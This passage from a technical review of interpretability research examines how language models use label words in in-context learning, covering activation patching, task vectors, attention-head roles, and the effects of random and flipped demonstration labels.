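| Retrieval: label words to the final colon | 58.33 | 59.35 |
| No demonstrations | 50.65 | 60.99 |
| Random guessing | 32.50 | 32.50 |

Blocking the merging step has a smaller effect than the three-step account predicts. If the review's class reaches the label word only through the colon, cutting that link should leave the final colon with nothing to match, so the loss should be close to the loss from blocking retrieval. Instead, it is about a third as large in Llama and a fifth as large in Falcon.

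Label words may get the class from another source, or they may contribute mostly their names. Gao and Gao's findings support the first explanation. In their models, the heads that write the class into a label position attend to the words of the preceding sentence, as Wang and colleagues' original account suggests. The two studies use different models and templates, so both routes may exist.

Cho and colleagues offer a separate argument against direct collection. On prompts where no demonstration has the correct label for the new text, Llama 3 8B scores 33.43%. Blocking the connections from the demonstration texts to their colons reduces this to 2.21%. The drop would be smaller, they argue, if label words collected information directly from the texts.

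The near-zero score doesn't show that label words fail to collect the texts directly. Every label in these demonstrations is wrong for the new text, so a model that copies any of them will fail. Accuracy rises to 56.38% when the final colon can't attend to the label words at all. Cho and colleagues attribute the near-zero score to colons becoming almost interchangeable without text, so that later layers match the final colon to earlier ones and copy the labels that follow. That could happen even if the label words had collected the texts directly.

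### Bypass routes

Cho and colleagues found that demonstrations still help Llama 3 8B after retrieval is blocked. They describe three bypasses that could explain this and leave a complete list to future work.

The process of encoding, merging and retrieval runs several times in parallel, at different depths. Heads in a single layer can carry out different steps, and information can skip layers. As a result, the steps form a clear sequence only in Llama 3 70B. In the other three models, they overlap too much to put in order. The ablations are for Llama 3 8B and Falcon 7B, so the causal evidence doesn't come from Llama 3 70B, where the sequence is clearest.

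Another bypass is direct decoding, in which the model turns the encoding of the new text, already present at the final colon, into an answer without using any demonstration. This would explain why both models in the table score above chance with no demonstrations. Direct decoding can also introduce bias. Some forerunner tokens favour "positive" or "negative" before any layer has run, and the final predictions of Llama 3 8B tend to favour the same label. Correcting for the model's predictions on a prompt with no new text removes this tendency.

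The third is the route from earlier colons to the final one. As the earlier ablation found, blocking it has only a small effect.

### Information that the model doesn't use

A comparison in Cho and colleagues gives a concrete case of the gap between what a probe can read and what a model uses. They decode the answer in Llama 3 70B in two ways, with the model's own output step and with the centroid classifier:

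| Hidden states taken from | Model's output step | Centroid classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 34 | 49.29% | 84.27% |
| Last layer | 66.19% | 83.24% |

In the last layer, both methods start from the same vectors, so the 17-point difference can't come from missing information. The classifier has learned from 256 labelled texts which region of the space goes with which label, whereas the model has only four demonstrations in its prompt. The layer-34 result shows that the classes are easy to separate less than halfway through the network, long before the output step can reliably produce the correct labels.

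*Unifying Attention Heads and Task Vectors via Hidden State Geometry* (2025) explains this gap with two properties of the hidden states. Separability is how easily a boundary can divide the classes. Alignment is how well the differences between the classes match the directions the output step uses for the label words.

Suppose the model predicts "positive" whenever the first coordinate of its state is above zero. If positive reviews produce the state (0.2, 3) and negative ones produce (0.2, −3), a centroid classifier labels every review correctly. The model still predicts "positive" every time, because it doesn't use the second coordinate, which is the only one that differs.

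The study finds that heads attending to the previous token help early layers increase separability, and that induction heads in later layers improve alignment. Demonstrations raise accuracy mainly by improving alignment. This is compatible with the order of Cho and colleagues' steps, and it suggests that demonstrations help the model less with recognising a positive review than with connecting it to the right word.

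A richer encoding at label positions also doesn't necessarily affect the answer. Gao and Gao replaced a demonstration's sentence with another of the same class and length. Copying the label-position activations from that prompt into the original run changed the margin by at most 0.06 nats. A probe might well tell the two sentences apart at the label word, but only their class affects the answer. The richer encoding at the colon could therefore consist largely of detail that is never used in this task.

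Gao and Gao found that their models never learned to use certain classes from demonstrations, such as those based on parity or on a word's third letter. Linear probes couldn't find these classes at the final arrow in any layer, but they could decode sentiment by layer 13. Gao and Gao call the link correlational. They also tried supplying the missing information by adding a class signal at the final arrow and at the label positions that matched the new text, which raised accuracy on parity prompts from 50% to 71%.

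### Sparse features at arrows and outputs

*Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning* (Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues, 2025) combines decoding with interventions. It uses sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rewrite a hidden state as a sum of a few components, called features, from a large set. The main model is Gemma-1 2B, and the prompts show word pairs such as "hot → cold" for antonyms. The arrow corresponds to the forerunner token, and the output word corresponds to the label.

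They find two groups of features that matter for these tasks. *Task-execution features* are active when the model is about to perform a task, and *task-detection features* are active right after a completed example of a task in the prompt. The table shows how each group's total activation is divided among positions.

| Position | Task-execution features | Task-detection features |
|---|---|---|
| Arrow | 89.80% | 0.0% |
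| Output word | 6.46% | 96.76% |
| Input word | 3.2% | 3.22% |
| Line break | 0.54% | 0.01% |

This division comes partly from how the researchers found the features. They obtained the execution features by decomposing task vectors, which are averages of hidden states at arrows, so strong activity at arrows is expected.

The causal test is better evidence. When Kharlapenko and colleagues removed the detection features while holding the attention patterns fixed, the matching execution features became substantially weaker. The effect was unusually small for two tasks, naming a person's profession and turning a verb into its "-ing" form. For most tasks, the model seems to use what it stores at output words to prepare its answer at a later arrow. This resembles the reading claim. However, the study doesn't show how content reaches the output words, because its search for connections covers only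 layers 10 to 17 of 18.

The causal mask also helps explain why the two positions hold different information. At the arrow in "hot → cold", the model can predict an antonym but hasn't yet processed one. The output word is the first position that can record how the two words are actually related. In a sentiment prompt, "Positive" is the first position where the model can combine the review with the label the prompt gives it. The colon may hold a better encoding of the review, but it can't hold that pairing because it comes before the label.

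## Moving activations between prompts at the label positions

Decoding shows that label positions and the colons before them hold information about the preceding text. Activation patching can test whether a model uses that information, and it allows more specific claims about label positions than blocking or deleting them does.

### A pair of prompts that differ in one place

Consider a prompt with arbitrary labels:

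```
The soup arrived cold -> bar
The band played beautifully -> foo
The waiter ignored us -> bar
The view was gorgeous -> foo
I would happily return ->
```

The right answer is "foo", because both pleasant sentences have that label. A second prompt replaces "gorgeous" with "horrible" and is otherwise identical. If both words are single tokens, the prompts have the same length, so each position in one has a counterpart in the other.

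The experimenter runs the model on the second prompt and saves its activations. The model then processes the first prompt again, but at chosen positions and layers the experimenter overwrites its activations with the saved ones. All later computation proceeds as usual. If *M* is the margin, the copied activations carry this share of the difference between the prompts:

$$\frac{M_{\text{patched}} - M_{\text{first}}}{M_{\text{second}} - M_{\text{first}}}$$

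Suppose the margin for "foo" is 1.0 nats on the first prompt and −1.0 on the second, and copying the activations at the last "foo" from the second prompt into the first lowers the first prompt's margin to −0.6. The share is −1.6/−2.0, or 0.8. Shares for different positions can add up to more than 1, because the same information may pass through several positions in turn.

If no later layer uses a piece of information, copying it leaves the answer unchanged, whereas a probe could still detect it. Patching also avoids a problem with the isolation and compression experiments, which removed the label's name or its link to the format along with any gathered content. The two prompts here have the same label and format, so only the class of the sentence can make a difference. As a control, copying from a third prompt with a different sentence of the same class, such as "The view was splendid", should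 change little.

The method detects only what differs between the two prompts. If the activation at the label position also encodes that the label follows an arrow, this pair can't reveal it, because the label follows an arrow in both prompts.

### Task vectors

Patching also led to the idea of a task vector. The experimenter takes the hidden state at the last arrow of a prompt such as "France → Paris, Peru → Lima, Kenya →" and inserts it at the arrow of a prompt with no demonstrations, such as "Japan →". If the model now answers "Tokyo", the inserted vector must have carried the information about which task to perform. Hendel and colleagues did this in 2023 with high accuracy and, as *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted* (2025) recounts, argued that the model compresses the demonstrations into such a vector. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) considers a task vector to have formed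 if inserting it works about as well as giving the demonstrations, and better than giving none.

In *Label Words as Local Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Zheng and colleagues tested on LLaMA-7B whether one vector at the end of the prompt is always enough, which would make the label positions only a step toward forming it. A single task vector works for naming a country's capital but does less well when the label depends on the length of a string. On the string-length task, the intact model's accuracy is 0.78, and a single vector from the final position gives 0.57 to 0.61. Patching the answer positions of the demonstrations in the middle layers gives 0.66.

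The two tasks differ in how much one demonstration reveals. "France → Paris" almost identifies the task, and the model already knows other capitals. A single labeled string fits many rules, so the model has to compare several demonstrations. Zheng and colleagues conclude that each demonstration's information first reaches that demonstration's answer position, where it forms what they call a local task vector. For some tasks, these vectors later merge into one at the end of the prompt, but not for categorization tasks.

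This supports the anchor account's emphasis on label words, though the gap between 0.61 and 0.66 is modest. The comparison also favours the answer positions, because there are several of them and they include the names of the labels, whereas a single vector has to hold all the information.

Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, offer a reason why one vector might not be enough. They conjecture that an inserted task vector acts like one demonstration, made by adding up the real ones with different weights. In the simplified transformers they analyse, a model with one demonstration $(x, y)$ responds to a new input $x_{\text{new}}$ with a multiple of

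$$y\,(x \cdot x_{\text{new}})$$

The expression in brackets is a single number, so the output always points along *y* or in the opposite direction, and the predictor can choose between at most two answers. Several separate demonstrations don't have this limit, because each contributes its own *y*. Dong and colleagues used this argument to predict that task vectors would fail on certain one-to-one mappings, and confirmed the failure in real language models. The capitals task probably avoids this limit because the model learned the capitals in training, so the vector only has to specify the task.

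They also computed saliency maps for a language model. In layer 10, each output word attends mainly to its own demonstration, and in layer 12 the final arrow attends broadly to all the output words. This matches the order Wang and colleagues proposed, although the evidence again comes from gradients.

### Testing whether the label-word route is enough

Task vectors show what information the final position holds but not how it got there. In *Contextualize-then-Aggregate*, Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (2025) used patching to trace how information reaches that position in Gemma-2 2B. They used five tasks on which the model scores between 88% and 100%: copying a word, capitalizing it, putting a verb in the past tense, naming a country's capital and naming an athlete's sport.

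They cut the connection between two positions by replacing the keys and values that one receives from the other in every layer. The replacements come from a prompt whose inputs and outputs are all random words. That prompt keeps the arrows and line breaks, so a cut removes information about the words but not the template.

In the simplest version of the anchor account, three kinds of connection should be enough: from each input to its own output, from each output to the final arrow, and from the new input to the final arrow. In the prompt "France → Paris, Peru → Lima, Kenya →", "Paris" could receive information from "France", and the final arrow could receive information from "Paris", "Lima" and "Kenya". Bakalova and colleagues cut every other connection except each position's connection to itself and those needed to write out the answer.

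The model kept at least 85% of its accuracy on three tasks, but less than 60% on the capitalization and capitals tasks. The lost accuracy depended on connections between demonstrations, from one input to the next and from one output to the next. Capitalization needed connections between all the outputs, not only neighbouring ones. With ten demonstrations, adding these connections restored at least 90% of the accuracy on every task, and did the same in the 9- and 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma-2.

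This experiment tests sufficiency directly, which Wang and colleagues' compression experiment only approximated. It confirms that output words can gather information from their inputs and pass it to the end of the prompt. But it also shows that "Lima" needs to gather information from the previous demonstration, which is compatible with the anchor account but not part of it. Wang and colleagues' isolation experiment would also have cut the connections between demonstrations.

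Cutting all connections to and from the earlier arrows did little harm, especially with ten demonstrations and in the 9-billion-parameter model. This conflicts with the route through the colon that Cho and colleagues describe. Bakalova and colleagues point out that Cho and colleagues' blocks may have removed information about the template, which their own cuts preserve. They also caution that their template separates input and output with punctuation, while Cho and colleagues' uses the word "label". The words before the output may matter more in a longer template.

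The output words mainly convey which task the demonstrations show. Bakalova and colleagues replaced the information the final arrow receives from these words with information from other valid demonstrations of the same task, and performance did not drop much. When the replacement came from mismatched pairs, the model largely failed. However, none of the five tasks is classification, so the answer usually doesn't appear among the demonstrations' outputs.

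### The label and the class travel separately

Gao and Gao study classification itself, in Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. Their main experiments use arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar", so the model can't answer from what the labels mean. To answer the example prompt, the model needs to know each demonstration's label and which class its sentence belongs to. They changed one of these facts at a time and checked whether the effect passed through the values or the keys at the label positions.

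To change the labels, they swapped "foo" and "bar" throughout the prompt and left the sentences alone. In Qwen, this changes the margin by −7.18 nats. Copying the values at the label positions in layers 21 to 29 (of 36, counting from zero) reproduces 86% of that change. In SmolLM3, copying both keys and values in the same range of layers reproduces 2.94 of 5.55 nats. The label's name is trivially present at its own position, but the model could have read it in any layer. These results show that much of the reading happens in the second half of the network, as the reading claim predicts.

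To change the class, they replaced one sentence with a sentence of the other class and kept its label. In Qwen, with six demonstrations, this moves the margin by −2.87 nats. Copying the keys at the label positions in layers 21 to 29 reproduces −2.35 of that, although an appendix lists the same figure as keys and values together. The separation is clearer for the eight heads whose attention best distinguishes the classes:

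| Copied into the intact run (Qwen) | Labels exchanged | One sentence's class changed |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | −7.18 | −2.87 |
| Values read by eight heads | −2.16 | +0.10 |
| Keys read by eight heads | +0.56 | −0.55 |

Exchanging the labels acts through the values, while changing a sentence acts through the keys. So the class helps determine where the final arrow attends, and the arrow copies the label's identity from there.

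The sentence experiment also helps with a comparison missing from Wang and colleagues' work. When a sentence changes, the arrow after it can change too. In this experiment, the earlier arrows and the sentence's own words kept their original activations, but copying the activations at the label positions still moved the answer by 82% of the full difference. If the final arrow had been getting the class mainly from other positions, the answer would have stayed where it was.

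In the same-class control, the new sentence changed the margin by only 0.08 nats, with an interval that included zero, so the large effects come from the change of class rather than the change of wording.

### How the class reaches the label position

About twenty attention heads in layers 10 to 23 carry the class from the words of each sentence to its label. In a given task, they all write along the same direction in the hidden state for both labels. One number is enough to distinguish two classes, since a positive value along this direction could mean a pleasant sentence and a negative value an unpleasant one.

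When Gao and Gao copy activations head by head, the twenty strongest of these writer heads account for 64% to 92% of the effect, but no single head accounts for more than 5%. Removing six of them does no more damage than removing six random heads from the same layers, so the evidence for this group comes from patching.

Adding a direction over several layers seems to work better than adding it all in one layer. For classes that SmolLM3 doesn't learn from demonstrations, Gao and Gao added the class direction to the label positions by hand, after supplying the class of the new sentence. Adding it in one layer raised the margin by 0.37 nats, and spreading the same amount over four layers raised it by 0.56. Doubling the amount reduced the single-layer gain to 0.20 and increased the four-layer gain to 0.69. Later layers may need to process what earlier ones have written.

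### A lookup worked by hand

At the final arrow, about ninety heads in the upper layers compare the class of the new sentence with the keys at the label positions. Gao and Gao call these readers. They describe a reader's attention with the ordinary softmax. Set the score of a label position with the wrong class to zero, and let *L* be the score of one with the matching class. The total weight on the matching label positions is then

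$$\frac{g\,e^{L}}{b + g\,e^{L} + e^{s} + r}$$

where *g* is the number of label positions with the matching class, *b* the number with the wrong class, *s* the score of the first token in the prompt, which acts as an attention sink, and *r* the contribution of all other positions.

In the example prompt, two of the four labels follow pleasant sentences, as the new sentence requires. This illustration uses invented values, *L* = 1 and *s* = 1, and ignores the other positions.

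| Position | Class of preceding sentence | Score | e^score | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First token | none | 1 | 2.72 | 0.27 |
| bar | unpleasant | 0 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| foo | pleasant | 1 | 2.72 | 0.27 |
| bar | unpleasant | 0 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| foo | pleasant | 1 | 2.72 | 0.27 |

The head gives "foo" a total attention weight of 0.54 and "bar" 0.20. Suppose a full unit of attention on "foo" would raise the margin by 0.5 nats, and a full unit on "bar" would lower it by 0.5 nats. The head then adds 0.5 × (0.54 − 0.20) = 0.17 nats to the margin in favour of "foo".

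Swapping the labels does not change the attention weights but reverses what the head copies, so the head's contribution becomes −0.17. Changing "gorgeous" to "horrible" lowers the score of the last "foo" to 0. The two "foo" positions then receive a total weight of 0.44 and the two "bar" positions a total of 0.24, so the contribution falls to 0.10.

The largest contribution Gao and Gao found for any one head in Qwen was about 0.2 nats, so 0.17 nats is close to the maximum. At about 0.2 nats per head, a margin of 1.3 nats requires at least seven heads, and the model uses many more.

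### Removing and keeping the reader heads

Removing twenty readers together in Qwen lowered the margin by 0.74 nats on prompts that Gao and Gao hadn't used to choose those readers. Removing twenty random heads from the same layers changed it by 0.02 nats. The intact margin on similar twelve-demonstration prompts is about 0.68 nats, so removing the readers eliminates roughly the whole preference for the right label. Removing any single reader had little effect, at most 0.09 nats.

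In another test, they changed a sentence's class and copied only the outputs of the twenty readers. With rare words as labels, this reproduced 1.08 nats of a 1.80-nat change. The same test on each model's own readers reproduced about half the change in Llama and all of it in SmolLM3.

A stricter test keeps the identified heads and replaces the outputs of all the others at the final arrow. Keeping 79 of Qwen's 1,152 heads reduced the margin from 1.14 to 0.67 nats for rare-word labels and from 0.55 to 0.27 for arbitrary symbols. Keeping a random set of about the same size left almost no margin. All other positions ran normally, so this tests how the final arrow reads the label positions, not how class information reached those positions.

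Other heads, which Gao and Gao call brakes, counteract the readers. They lower the score of whichever label came last, which offsets the readers' tendency to attend more to recent labels. Removing 24 brakes raised the margin by 1.39 nats, compared with 0.22 for removing random heads.

### The signal that a label has repeated

When the early heads described for LLaMA-33B detect a repeated label, the readers attend more to the labels. Heads in layers 20 to 23 collect information about the repetition at the final arrow, where one direction in the hidden state represents it. In Qwen, prompts with repeated labels score about +18 along this direction, and otherwise identical prompts with four distinct labels score about −21.

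The signal works mainly by lowering the score of the first token. Gao and Gao added it to prompts with distinct labels and measured the first token's score relative to that of the matching labels. For three strong readers, this relative score fell by 1.75, 3.25 and 3.65 nats, while a random direction of the same size changed it by at most 0.2. In the worked example, suppose the first token scores 4 instead of 1 when no label has repeated. It then takes 88% of the attention and the two matching labels get 9%, so the head copies almost nothing useful even though every label position still holds its class.

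The evidence for this part of the account is less complete. Disabling the sixteen strongest repeat detectors lowers the signal from +18.3 to −0.3, about half the distance to −21, and the source of the other half is unknown. Only a quarter to a third of the signal's effect on the answer passes through the twenty readers' queries. In SmolLM3, disabling the detectors raised the margin by 0.90 nats, although the account predicts a fall. Gao and Gao think those heads also carry other information, and they claim a link from the detectors to the answer only in Qwen.

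Experiments on small transformers trained from scratch suggest why a model might learn such a signal. Gao and Gao first trained them on prompts where looking up the label always gave the right answer, and none of the six runs formed a repeat signal. They then changed the training data so that a lookup never gave the right answer when all the labels were distinct. Four of five runs learned this version, and all four formed the signal. In ordinary text, a repeated label may likewise be better evidence that the prompt contains a consistent rule.

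### Predictions that failed

The attention formula fits well within one prompt length. For prompts with twelve demonstrations, it matched the measured attention to within 0.1 for 127 of 140 heads in Qwen and 124 of 125 in Llama. It also predicted attention, without refitting, on prompts with one label position per class, with median errors of 0.07 in Qwen and 0.04 in Llama.

The formula failed on prompts with eighteen demonstrations. Gao and Gao had set a median error of 0.07 as their limit and found 0.15 in Qwen and 0.13 in Llama, almost always because the formula predicted too much attention. Each head seems to give a nearly fixed total to the matching labels, so each label gets less attention when there are more demonstrations. One head's total was 0.18 with six matching labels and 0.19 with nine. Gao and Gao can't explain why the total changes so little.

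They also predicted that removing the seven heads with the largest direct effects on the output would lower the margin by 0.3 to 0.5 nats. It fell by 0.16, with an interval that included zero. They expected further training of Qwen on prompts with many demonstrations to strengthen the brakes. The brakes' effect was 1.32 nats after that training and 1.44 after the same training with few demonstrations, so the extra demonstrations made no difference.

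They also expected that if there are many readers only because each one's output is small, amplifying a few should make up for removing the rest. With rare-word labels, removing seventeen of the twenty readers lowered the margin by 0.89 nats. Quadrupling the output of the other three recovered only about half of that, so the readers must differ in what they carry.

The basic finding that the model uses a class and a label at each label position holds despite these failures. But they show that the account is less complete in describing how the readers work together.

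### The depth at which the class arrives

Qwen's writer heads are well after the first five layers, where isolation did the most damage in the experiments by Wang and colleagues. In Llama, the corresponding stage is around layers 11 to 15 of 28. If the relative depth in GPT2-XL were the same as in Qwen, the class would reach the label positions between about layers 14 and 32, which is outside both of Wang and colleagues' main blocks (layers 1 to 5 and 44 to 48).

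A patching experiment in Llama seems to settle the question. Gao and Gao changed a sentence's class and copied the keys and values at the label positions, seven layers at a time:

| Layers | Change in margin (nats) |
|---|---|
| 0–6 | −0.02 |
| 7–13 | −0.15 |
| 14–20 | −0.15 |
| 21–27 | −0.04 |
| Whole change between the prompts | −0.23 |

They infer that the early layers haven't yet written the class, but the first row doesn't establish this, because copying keys and values changes only what attention can read from the label positions in those layers. If the class arrived in layer 3 and no head read it until layer 15, the first row would still be close to zero. Copying in layers 7 to 13 does have an effect, so the class has reached the label positions by layer 13. The whole change in this model is also less than a tenth of the change in Qwen.

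The writer heads are better evidence for late gathering because they were identified by what they add to the label positions. But 8% to 36% of the effect lies outside the top twenty heads.

The two studies may also be measuring different things. Gao and Gao's prompts differ only in the class of a sentence, so their results concern only the class. When Wang and colleagues isolate the label words, they also remove the information that a label follows a colon, which a model could well gather in the first few layers. In their AGNews example, label words drop out of the most probable next words while the predicted class stays the same. Early layers might supply the format and middle layers the class, in which case both sets of results would be right.

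The models and prompts also differ. GPT2-XL is several years older than Qwen3, and its prompts used "Positive" and "Negative" as labels. Bakalova and colleagues find that connections between demonstrations act mostly in the lower half of Gemma-2 2B, and that output words pass information to the final arrow mostly in the middle and upper layers. This order matches the two claims in the anchor account, but neither these results nor Gao and Gao's single out the first five layers.

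A more direct test would be to take two prompts that differ in one sentence's class and patch the hidden state at the label position from one prompt into the other after each layer. The effect should be near zero until information about the class starts to reach that position. In GPT2-XL, this would show whether that happens by layer 5.

### Prompts with one demonstration per class

The repeat signal creates another difficulty. With one demonstration per class, Gao and Gao's model gave the right label only about 20% of the time. That rose to between 60% and 80% with two per class, and to 96% with six. A label that appeared only once didn't cause a problem if other labels in the prompt repeated. Wang and colleagues' main experiments used one demonstration per class, so no label repeated. If GPT2-XL worked like Qwen, the readers would have been mostly inactive.

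The 20% is less damaging than it looks, because Wang and colleagues compared only the label words with one another. When all four labels in a prompt are distinct, Qwen3-4B produces a label as its next word only 10% of the time, but its average margin is still +0.24 nats, so it tends to rank the right label above the alternative. Many of its failures could count as successes by Wang and colleagues' measure.

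The strength of the signal also varies between models. Llama-3.2-3B still produces a label 67% of the time on the same kind of prompt, while GPT2-XL and GPT-J may have a weaker signal or none. Wang and colleagues found much the same patterns with two demonstrations per class, which would be surprising if repetition triggered the whole process.

Meaningful labels change the task too. A model can connect a pleasant review with "Positive" without any lookup, and Gao and Gao find that with such labels about half of the margin depends on the meaning of the words. GPT2-XL scores only 61.3% on SST-2, so it may have looked up very little from its two demonstrations. If so, Wang and colleagues' interventions on SST-2 would mostly have measured other effects of the demonstrations, such as making label words likely to come next.

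## Swapped, random and meaningless labels

If a model stores each text's class at its label word, and copies the label wherever the stored class matches the new text, wrong labels should lower its accuracy. Suppose a prompt has eight pleasant and eight unpleasant reviews, labelled at random. A pleasant new review matches eight label positions, on average four with "Positive" and four with "Negative". Copying from them doesn't help the model choose the right label, so accuracy should fall to about 50%. If every label is wrong, all eight matching positions hold "Negative", and the model should get nearly every review wrong.

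A year before Wang and colleagues published their account, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) reported in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* that random labels in the demonstrations barely hurt performance.

### Random labels in twelve models

Min and colleagues compared prompts that had no demonstrations, sixteen demonstrations with correct labels, or sixteen with random labels. They tested models from GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) to GPT-3 (175 billion) on 16 classification and 10 multiple-choice datasets, but ran the two largest models on only six of the datasets.

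Random labels lowered scores by 0 to 5 points in nearly all models, averaging 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. Labels that were all wrong lowered scores more in some cases. GPT-J, for example, lost nearly 10 points in classification, though it still did better than with no demonstrations. Min and colleagues concluded that models mostly know from pre-training which texts go with which labels, and that demonstrations help by showing the possible labels, the kind of text and the format.

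This is consistent with the claim that label words gather information from the example texts. The decoding results showed that the heads that copy a text's encoding into its label word work much the same whether the label is right or wrong. But if the class stored in the label word helped to choose the answer, wrong labels should have done far more harm.

The twelve "models" are six language models, each run in two ways. In the direct method, the model reads a text and predicts its label, as in Wang and colleagues' prompts. In the channel method, the label comes first, and the model scores how probable the text is after each label. The causal mask then prevents a label word from gathering information from its own text, so the six channel models can't test the claim that label words do this.

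In the direct runs, GPT-2 Large, GPT-J and a 6.7-billion-parameter model were not significantly better than chance on many of the classification datasets, so their accuracy on those datasets had little room to fall.

Direct models scored 5 to 16 points lower with random English words as labels than with random labels from the right set. The model evidently uses the label words in a prompt to identify the possible answers, regardless of which texts they follow.

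### Datasets where correct labels matter

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*, replied that the averages hide large differences between datasets. They varied the share of correct labels in the demonstrations on 17 classification datasets and fitted a straight line to the accuracies. The slope for all datasets together was as high as 0.309, so going from all correct labels to half correct would lower accuracy by about 15 percentage points. For single datasets, the slope ranged from slightly below zero to 0.815.

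The most extreme case was a hate-speech dataset, where GPT-J's accuracy differed by as much as 80 points between all-correct and all-wrong labels. A lopsided dataset could produce this gap even if the model doesn't match texts with labels, so the gap is weaker evidence of matching than it looks. Suppose nine in ten posts are harmless, in both the demonstrations and the test set, and the model always gives the most common label in its prompt. It would score 90% with correct labels, by always answering "harmless", and 10% with every label in the prompt flipped, by always answering "hateful". Min and colleagues reduced this problem by using macro-F1, which gives each class equal weight, whereas Kim and colleagues mainly used accuracy.

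Two other findings by Kim and colleagues help explain the disagreement. Label correctness mattered less with the channel method, as we would expect from the causal mask, although they suggest the reason is that longer outputs depend more on pre-training. It also mattered little on tasks where the model barely beat guessing, so some of the apparent insensitivity to wrong labels is just poor performance.

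Their GPT-J results also cover two of the datasets that Wang and colleagues used. With random labels and the direct method, GPT-J scored 53.6% on SST-2 and 28.1% on TREC, where guessing gives 50% and 16.7%. So knowing what "Positive" means was not enough for GPT-J to classify film reviews well in that set-up.

### Flipped labels and the other meaning of "anchor"

Random labels follow no consistent rule, so a model that ignores them may be behaving sensibly. With flipped labels, every positive review in the prompt is labeled "Negative" and every negative one "Positive", so a model that follows the demonstrations should flip its own answers too. In 2023 Wei and colleagues found that large models can do this, while small ones answer according to what the label words mean.

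In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, Krishna Kumar (2025) tested eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, from the LLaMA, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma families. The eight datasets cover sentiment, topics, hate speech, paraphrases and whether one sentence follows from another. Each prompt had one, two, four or eight demonstrations. The table gives results for LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct with eight demonstrations. The first three columns of figures show accuracy by the true labels, and the last shows how often the answer followed the flipped rule.

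| Dataset | No demonstrations | Correct labels | Flipped labels | Follows the flipped rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 90.4% | 92.5% | 47.4% | 52.6% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 92.4% | 93.7% | 48.4% | 51.6% |
| AG News | 76.0% | 85.6% | 43.9% | 20.8% |
| QQP (paraphrases) | 40.6% | 78.4% | 71.6% | 28.4% |
| Average of all eight | 69.5% | 79.3% | 52.8% | 38.2% |

Krishna Kumar concludes that models of this size can't override the meaning of their labels with a few demonstrations. His main evidence is a "semantic override rate" of zero, but this rate would be zero even for a model that followed the flipped rule perfectly. It counts only answers that match both the true label and the flipped one, and those two labels always differ.

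On SST-2, flipping the labels lowers accuracy from 92.5% to 47.4%. The demonstrations therefore have a large effect, but they don't fully override the original labels, and the answers split about evenly between the original and flipped labels. The effect was still growing with the number of demonstrations. On the sentiment tasks, accuracy fell by 5 to 10 points with one flipped example and by more than 40 with eight.

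The prompts also make it harder for a model to follow flipped labels, because they begin with an instruction to classify the review's sentiment as POS or NEG, which the flipped demonstrations contradict. Wang and colleagues' prompts contain no instruction, so a model might follow flipped labels more readily with them.

Krishna Kumar's study uses "anchor" in a different sense. For Wang and colleagues, an anchor is a label word in the prompt whose position collects information that later layers use. For Krishna Kumar, it is the meaning that a word such as "positive" acquired in pre-training, which keeps the answer from changing when the demonstrations contradict that meaning. The two can work against each other, because the more a model relies on the word's meaning, the less it needs information stored at the label's position. On SST-2 with correct labels, for example, 89.8% of the model's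 answers were the same as with no demonstrations.

### Dividing the margin into two parts

Gao and Gao measured how much each influence contributes. They wrote the same prompts twice, once with natural labels and once with the two labels exchanged. In shortened form, a pair looks like this:

```
The kitten slept by the window -> animal
The soup was thick with lentils -> food
The fox crossed the road ->
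```

```
The kitten slept by the window -> food
The soup was thick with lentils -> animal
The fox crossed the road ->
```

The right answer is the one that the demonstrations imply, so it is "animal" in the first prompt and "food" in the second. The meaning of the words favours "animal" in both. It therefore raises the margin in the first prompt and lowers it in the second, while the demonstrations raise it in both. If *R* is the part that follows the demonstrations and *P* the part that follows word meaning, then

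$$M_{\text{natural}} = R + P, \qquad M_{\text{flipped}} = R - P$$

and so

$$R = \frac{M_{\text{natural}} + M_{\text{flipped}}}{2}, \qquad P = \frac{M_{\text{natural}} - M_{\text{flipped}}}{2}$$

Gao and Gao measured average margins in Qwen3-4B of 5.40 nats with natural labels and 0.35 with flipped ones. For a pair with these margins, *R* is 5.75/2, or about 2.87, and *P* is 5.05/2, or about 2.52, so the demonstrations and the meaning of the words contribute almost equally. With flipped labels, the two contributions nearly cancel, which may also be why the answers in Krishna Kumar's sentiment tests split so evenly.

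The calculation assumes the demonstrations help equally in both prompts. If the conflict in the flipped prompt weakens the lookup, the result is slightly off. For instance, if the lookup adds 3.2 nats with natural labels and 2.5 with flipped ones, the formulas give *R* as the average, 2.85, and add the remaining 0.35 to *P*.

Gao and Gao then repeated their test with meaningful labels, keeping only the heads they had identified with arbitrary ones. In Qwen3-4B, *R* fell by 2.16 nats from 2.86. The SmolLM3 and Llama models kept about 45% of *R*. Most of the lost *R* came from other heads that do the same kinds of work, many of which attend to the label words but barely affect the answer when the labels are arbitrary. With 110 more heads kept in Qwen, *R* was 0.16 nats below its value in the intact model, within the margin of error. A word like "animal" seems to reach the output through many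 more heads than "foo" does.

They place *P* outside this set of heads. One piece of evidence is that removing most of the feed-forward blocks lowers the margin by 3.8 nats with natural labels and only 1.1 with arbitrary symbols. But both losses are about 70% of Qwen3-4B's intact margins, which are 5.40 and 1.62 nats, so this comparison doesn't show that the blocks matter especially for meaning.

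The split doesn't locate *P* either. The model might predict "animal" directly from the fox, without using the demonstrations. Or the final arrow might attend to the label "animal" in the prompt because the word resembles the class of the new sentence, and copy it. In the second case, the model reads from a label position but uses no information gathered there. An experiment with meaningful labels could then support the reading claim even if the gathering claim were false.

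### Larger and instruction-tuned models

Gao and Gao repeated the measurement in four sizes of Qwen3, with 96 pairs of natural and flipped prompts for each. The prompts had twelve demonstrations and covered topic, language, sentiment, and distinguishing questions from statements. All margins are in nats.

| | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary symbols as labels | 0.32 | 0.87 | 1.62 | 2.43 |
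| Natural labels | 2.18 | 3.30 | 5.40 | 6.74 |
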